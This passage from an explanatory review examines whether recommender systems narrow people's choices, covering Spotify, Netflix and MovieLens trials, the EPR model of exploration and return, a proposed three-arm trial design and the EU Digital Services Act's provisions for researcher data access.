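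This trial is one of the few to measure the number of distinct items, and EPR would have changed how its result was interpreted. Volunteers spent 25.8% of their time with the blank page and 24.6% with the usual icons, so they had about 5% more time with the blank page. If their visits rose in proportion, EPR's growth exponent of 0.83 implies about 4% more distinct sites without any change in behaviour. This difference in time could account for over a quarter of the reported effect.

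The unanimous result is also surprising because the median increase was only 12%. If a typical volunteer visited 100 sites in each setting, EPR's formula implies that about one person in six would have visited more sites with the usual icons by chance. At 400 sites per setting, about two people in 80 would still have done so. The volunteers may have visited many more sites than that, or their browsing may have been unusually regular, but the experiment is worth repeating.

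Bharadhwaj and Srivastava also report that "exploration", which they defined as visits to the quarter of sites that each person visited least, rose by about 50% with the blank page. On average, people went to each of these sites about eight times in two months, so most of the visits were returns. In EPR's terms, the usual icons seem to have concentrated returns on favourites, but the study does not show that the icons stopped people from discovering new sites.

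### Podcasts and music on Spotify

The Spotify podcast trial, in which individual and collective diversity moved in opposite directions, had no control group without recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries for two weeks in spring 2019. None had played a podcast on Spotify before. Each person's home screen had a row of ten podcasts, either personalised or popular with people of the same age, gender and country. The row disappeared once the person played or followed any podcast.

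Personalisation raised the number of people who tried a podcast by 36% and the number of plays by 29%. To measure individual diversity, the researchers used Shannon entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories:

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's plays in category *c*. Entropy is zero when all the plays are in one category and highest when they are spread evenly over all 13. The direction of the result depends on whom the average includes:

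| People included | Change in entropy with personalisation |
|---|---|
| All users, counting non-listeners as zero | +21.2% |
| Users who played at least one podcast | −11.5% |
| Users who would have played one with either list (estimated) | −11.3% |

The top row shows an increase because personalisation led more people to listen at all. The middle row compares different kinds of people, since many listeners in the personalised group would not have played anything from the popular list. The bottom row avoids both problems, but the researchers had to use a statistical model to estimate who belonged in it.

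Even that figure may partly reflect how podcasts are labelled. A Spotify podcast can have several category tags, and Holtz and colleagues split each play evenly among them. Someone who plays one podcast with four tags has an entropy of 1.39, while someone who plays three podcasts that share a single tag has an entropy of zero. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer tags.

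The trial therefore measured how similar and how evenly spread each person's podcasts were, not how many podcasts they discovered. Researchers could not have fitted an EPR baseline, because nobody in the trial had a podcast history.

The effects faded quickly once the trial ended. EPR would predict longer-lasting effects, because in the model people return most to the items they discover first. Spotify varied how often podcasts appeared on home screens in the following months, so the fading is not a clean test of EPR. It is still a reason not to use plain EPR to project a two-week effect over a year.

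Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the retailer's because the algorithms, settings and measures differed. Different control groups could also explain much of the conflict over collective diversity. Suppose 100 people would choose 60 different podcasts without recommendations, 10 from a list of hits and 40 from personalised lists. Personalisation then raises variety compared with the list of hits, which was Spotify's comparison, and lowers it compared with no recommendations, which was the retailer's.

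Holtz and colleagues summarise a news-site trial by Claussen and colleagues (2019) in which personalisation reduced individual diversity even in sections that were not personalised. The Spotify trial showed a similar but weaker effect. Among people who listened from each part of the app, entropy was 17.7% lower for plays from the home screen and 3.3% lower for plays from elsewhere. This suggests that researchers should not treat a person's unaided choices during a trial as a baseline unaffected by the recommender.

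Spotify's logs cover far more people than its trials. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. Like Mok and colleagues, they measured variety by how widely a person's songs were spread in a space where similar songs are close together. Most people chose more varied songs for themselves than Spotify chose for them. Between July 2018 and July 2019, people whose listening became more varied also shifted towards choosing for themselves.

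This is evidence about similarity, which EPR does not predict. It also doesn't show that algorithms made anyone's listening less varied. Anderson and colleagues point out that someone may use the radio feature when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. They also ran a week-long randomised test with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, but they measured plays and skips, not diversity. Ranking playlists by each listener's taste instead of by popularity raised plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad ones. If explorers and keepers differ in a similar way, an average effect could conceal very different effects on the two groups.

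Variety of taste was fairly stable. People's scores correlated at 0.72 from one month to the next and still at 0.56 after a year. That supports classifying people before a trial, although the monthly correlation also shows how noisy a single month's score is.

### Newer trials compare one recommender with another

The largest recent trial, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with one that Netflix kept improving. In early 2025, the improvements moved plays from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. People also watched more and relied more on recommendations. The paper explains this with a simple model in which the system recommends a hit when it has too little evidence about a viewer's taste. A better system needs less evidence to identify a viewer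 who would prefer a less popular title.

The Netflix trial's result contradicts the idea that better recommenders inevitably funnel everyone towards hits. But the trial measured how Netflix's total viewing was spread over titles, and that spread could have been the same if each viewer had watched fewer titles and different viewers had watched different ones. Because 8.6 million people were assigned at random, researchers could test whether individual choices narrowed by counting the distinct titles each person watched, without using EPR.

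In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Netflix researchers fit a demand model to data on two million US users and about 7,000 titles to estimate the effect of removing personalisation. The model predicts that showing everyone the most popular titles would cut viewing by 12% and greatly reduce the diversity of what people watch. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16% and raise diversity only slightly. The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment that made some categories of title more or less prominent. Its predictions of which titles people would switch between had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

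The model also estimates how much habit contributes. People who get a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. The model attributes 51% of that gap to the system picking people who were already more likely to watch the title, 42% to those people responding more strongly to the recommendation, and only 7% to the effect of showing the title to a randomly chosen user.

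Other platforms have tested whether they can deliberately widen users' choices. A field experiment on Pinterest, an image-sharing service, gave people in six countries suggestions with a more balanced range of skin tones. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports that engagement with previously underrepresented images rose by 15% and overall activity did not change. Users' choices became more balanced across groups, which is a change in evenness and can happen without a user looking at more images.

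*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) describes a month-long trial in 2021 with 516,201 users of an Asian video platform. The trial tested a new system that added a prediction of curiosity to the usual relevance score, while a control group kept the usual recommender. Comparing the groups can show whether the new system widens choices relative to the old one, but not whether the old one had narrowed them.

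On social media, a chronological feed is the closest equivalent to switching personalisation off. Milli and colleagues used one as the baseline in their Twitter experiment and found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional and hostile posts. They did not measure how many accounts or topics people read. When they considered ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead, hostile content fell, but echo chambers may have become stronger.

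### What the MovieLens trials add

MovieLens is a non-commercial site that recommends films without hosting them, and academics can run trials on it without a company's permission. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomised films instead of people. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site would have ranked highest into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films from only the first group. The researchers asked users how good they expected some films in the second group to be, and did nothing with the third.

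Users watched 1.2% of the films the site neither recommended nor asked about, 1.4% of those in the group it only asked about and 3.0% of those in the recommended group. About 40% of viewings in the recommended group would have happened anyway (1.2/3.0). Because the films compared were equally suitable for the same person, this is direct evidence of how far recommendations repeat what people were about to choose.

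This result does not show whether anyone's choices narrowed. People may have watched an extra recommended film instead of another unfamiliar film, an old favourite or no film at all. EPR would not answer this question either, because its return rule suits things people choose repeatedly, and Aridor and colleagues assume in their model that people watch each film at most once.

The trial in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the design needed for a test of explorers and keepers. Before it began, the researchers divided 1,859 active users into two groups by how varied their past ratings were. Within each group, some users got a row of deliberately broad recommendations, some got the same row with a slider to adjust its breadth, and some kept the old page. The trial lasted six weeks, with three more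 months of follow-up.

The researchers reported no significant differences in how varied people's rated films were, but they did find other differences. During the follow-up, people with narrow tastes who had used the slider looked at more film pages per visit than the control group, 2.4 against 1.7. People with broad tastes who had seen the broad row added fewer films to their wish lists, 0.5 per visit against 0.9. Some such differences would arise by chance, since the researchers compared several groups on eight measures.

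In the control groups, people classified as narrow rated slightly more varied films during the trial than people classified as broad, with average variety scores of 0.365 and 0.346. The gap widened during the follow-up. Either the original classification did not capture a lasting habit, or the later scores were unreliable because people rated too few films, about six in the narrow group and nine in the broad one. Classifying people in advance prevents a treatment from changing who belongs to each group, but it doesn't separate different kinds of people if the classification is noisy.

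Sun and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues as evidence that people's viewing narrows over time even without recommendations. In the same study, as Bharadhwaj and Srivastava summarise it, users who followed recommendations received more varied ones than users who ignored them. Users chose whether to follow recommendations, so this comparison has the same weakness as those in music logs. Both findings concern similarity, but they illustrate why a before-and-after comparison needs a baseline that allows for a decline without recommendations.

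### A trial that could settle the matter

Existing trials each have some of the features needed to test for narrowing, but none has them all. A trial that did would randomly assign a platform's users to one of three versions of the service: the personalised one, one that ranks items by popularity or date, and one with only search and the user's own library. Researchers could then separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of having any suggestions at all, which the retail and Spotify trials do not do.

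The trial should last several months, so that the novelty wears off and the recommender retrains many times on people's new choices. Platforms already have much of what they need to run one. Netflix periodically holds back improvements from a small fraction of members, and Spotify has kept some groups of users out of its home-screen experiments for long periods.

A long trial also reduces a problem that random assignment cannot solve. Narrowing means choosing fewer distinct items in the same number of choices, but recommendations change how many choices people make. Suppose 80% of people with recommendations and 60% of people without them make 200 choices in a month. Comparing only those people would repeat the problem in the middle row of the podcast table, because the recommendations affected who reached 200. If the trial continues until nearly everyone has made 200 choices, researchers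 can compare almost complete groups. They should also report results by calendar time, which include everyone and do not depend on matching the number of choices.

The platform would need to log what it showed people, including items they scrolled past, as well as what they chose. Researchers could then see whether someone stopped listening to new artists because the service stopped showing them or because the person began scrolling past them.

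They would also classify people as explorers or keepers from several months of earlier records, and assign each type to the three versions separately. They should compare people with short and long histories as well. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) found in film and music data that more novelty stopped helping users with short histories sooner than it did other users. This suggests that newcomers and long-standing users may need separate estimates. It does not show how people would react to a service that recommended more novel items, because the measures of benefit included whether a system's list contained the next item a person chose.

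Even with random assignment, recommendations can influence the control group through other people's choices. Assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same version would reduce this influence, but the trial would need more people.

EPR would mainly make the trial more precise. Suppose the number of new artists in 200 choices varies among listeners with a standard deviation of 20, mostly because some people explore more than others. Fitting a baseline for each listener before the trial might reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 11. The trial would then need about 1,900 people per group instead of 6,300 to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of one new artist per listener at the usual 5% significance level. If EPR fits badly, the trial loses some precision but the comparison between groups remains fair, whereas a bad fit is a much more serious problem in a log with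 no control group.

When everyone has a similar history, a simple average of each person's past new-item rate would provide much of this benefit. EPR is more useful when one listener knows 100 artists and another knows 1,000, because it predicts different new-item rates for them even if their ρ is the same.

Researchers can also use the model to project an effect beyond the trial. If recommendations lowered ρ by 10%, a listener who started with ρ = 0.6, γ = 0.21 and 100 known artists would find about four fewer new artists in the next 200 choices, leaving the total number of known artists only 3% lower. After 10,000 choices, the total would be about 8% lower. The percentage gap would hardly grow after that, because someone who knows fewer artists explores more. This projection assumes that the effect on ρ is permanent, so researchers should check it against the later months of the trial before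 projecting years ahead.

### What EU law makes possible

Pappalardo and colleagues point out in their survey that outsiders seldom get to run such trials or see their results. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some leverage over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include YouTube, TikTok and Amazon's marketplace, along with Google Maps and the main app stores, which matter for research on places and apps. The rules don't cover a service such as Netflix, which licenses its own catalogue instead of hosting what users upload.

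Article 38 requires these very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. Such a feed may still rank items by popularity or date, so it resembles the middle version in the proposed trial rather than the one without suggestions. People who switch to it are also unlikely to be typical, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of profiling with the effect of whatever made them switch.

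A platform could get around this by inviting a random half of its users to try the unprofiled feed. Suppose the invitation raises the share who use it from 2% to 12%, and the invited half watches an average of 0.5 more new channels per 100 views than the other half. If the invitation affects viewing only by getting people to switch, the additional 10% who switched must account for the whole difference, so they gained an average of 0.5/0.10, or five new channels per 100 views. Researchers without a platform's help could run the same experiment with volunteers who agree to share their viewing records, or build a small service of their own. *WatchLens* (2026) describes software for building such a service for video, and a small test in which people returned to the main feed more often when the suggestions beside a video covered varied categories.

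Articles 34 and 35 require the same large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks from the design of their recommenders, and to take measures against them. The listed risks include harm to fundamental rights, civic debate and people's well-being, but do not explicitly include narrower choices. A platform could therefore comply without counting the distinct channels its users watch, unless it or a regulator treats narrower choices as part of a listed risk, such as a threat to media pluralism.

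Article 40 is more useful for research because it lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data. A national regulator decides whether to approve them and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

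The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect that October. Researchers may request data such as individual histories of what people saw and engaged with, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests (randomised trials). The individual histories would show the recommendations people ignored as well as those they followed, and the test results could include long holdouts a platform has already run.

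Article 40 does not let researchers require a platform to run a new trial. If a platform has never withheld recommendations from anyone, its data cannot include a random control group, and researchers would again need a personal baseline. In a good request for a study of narrowing, researchers would therefore first ask which holdouts exist, how long they lasted and what the people in them saw instead. They would then ask for each person's choices in order, starting several months before the holdout, with a stable identifier for every channel, artist or app.
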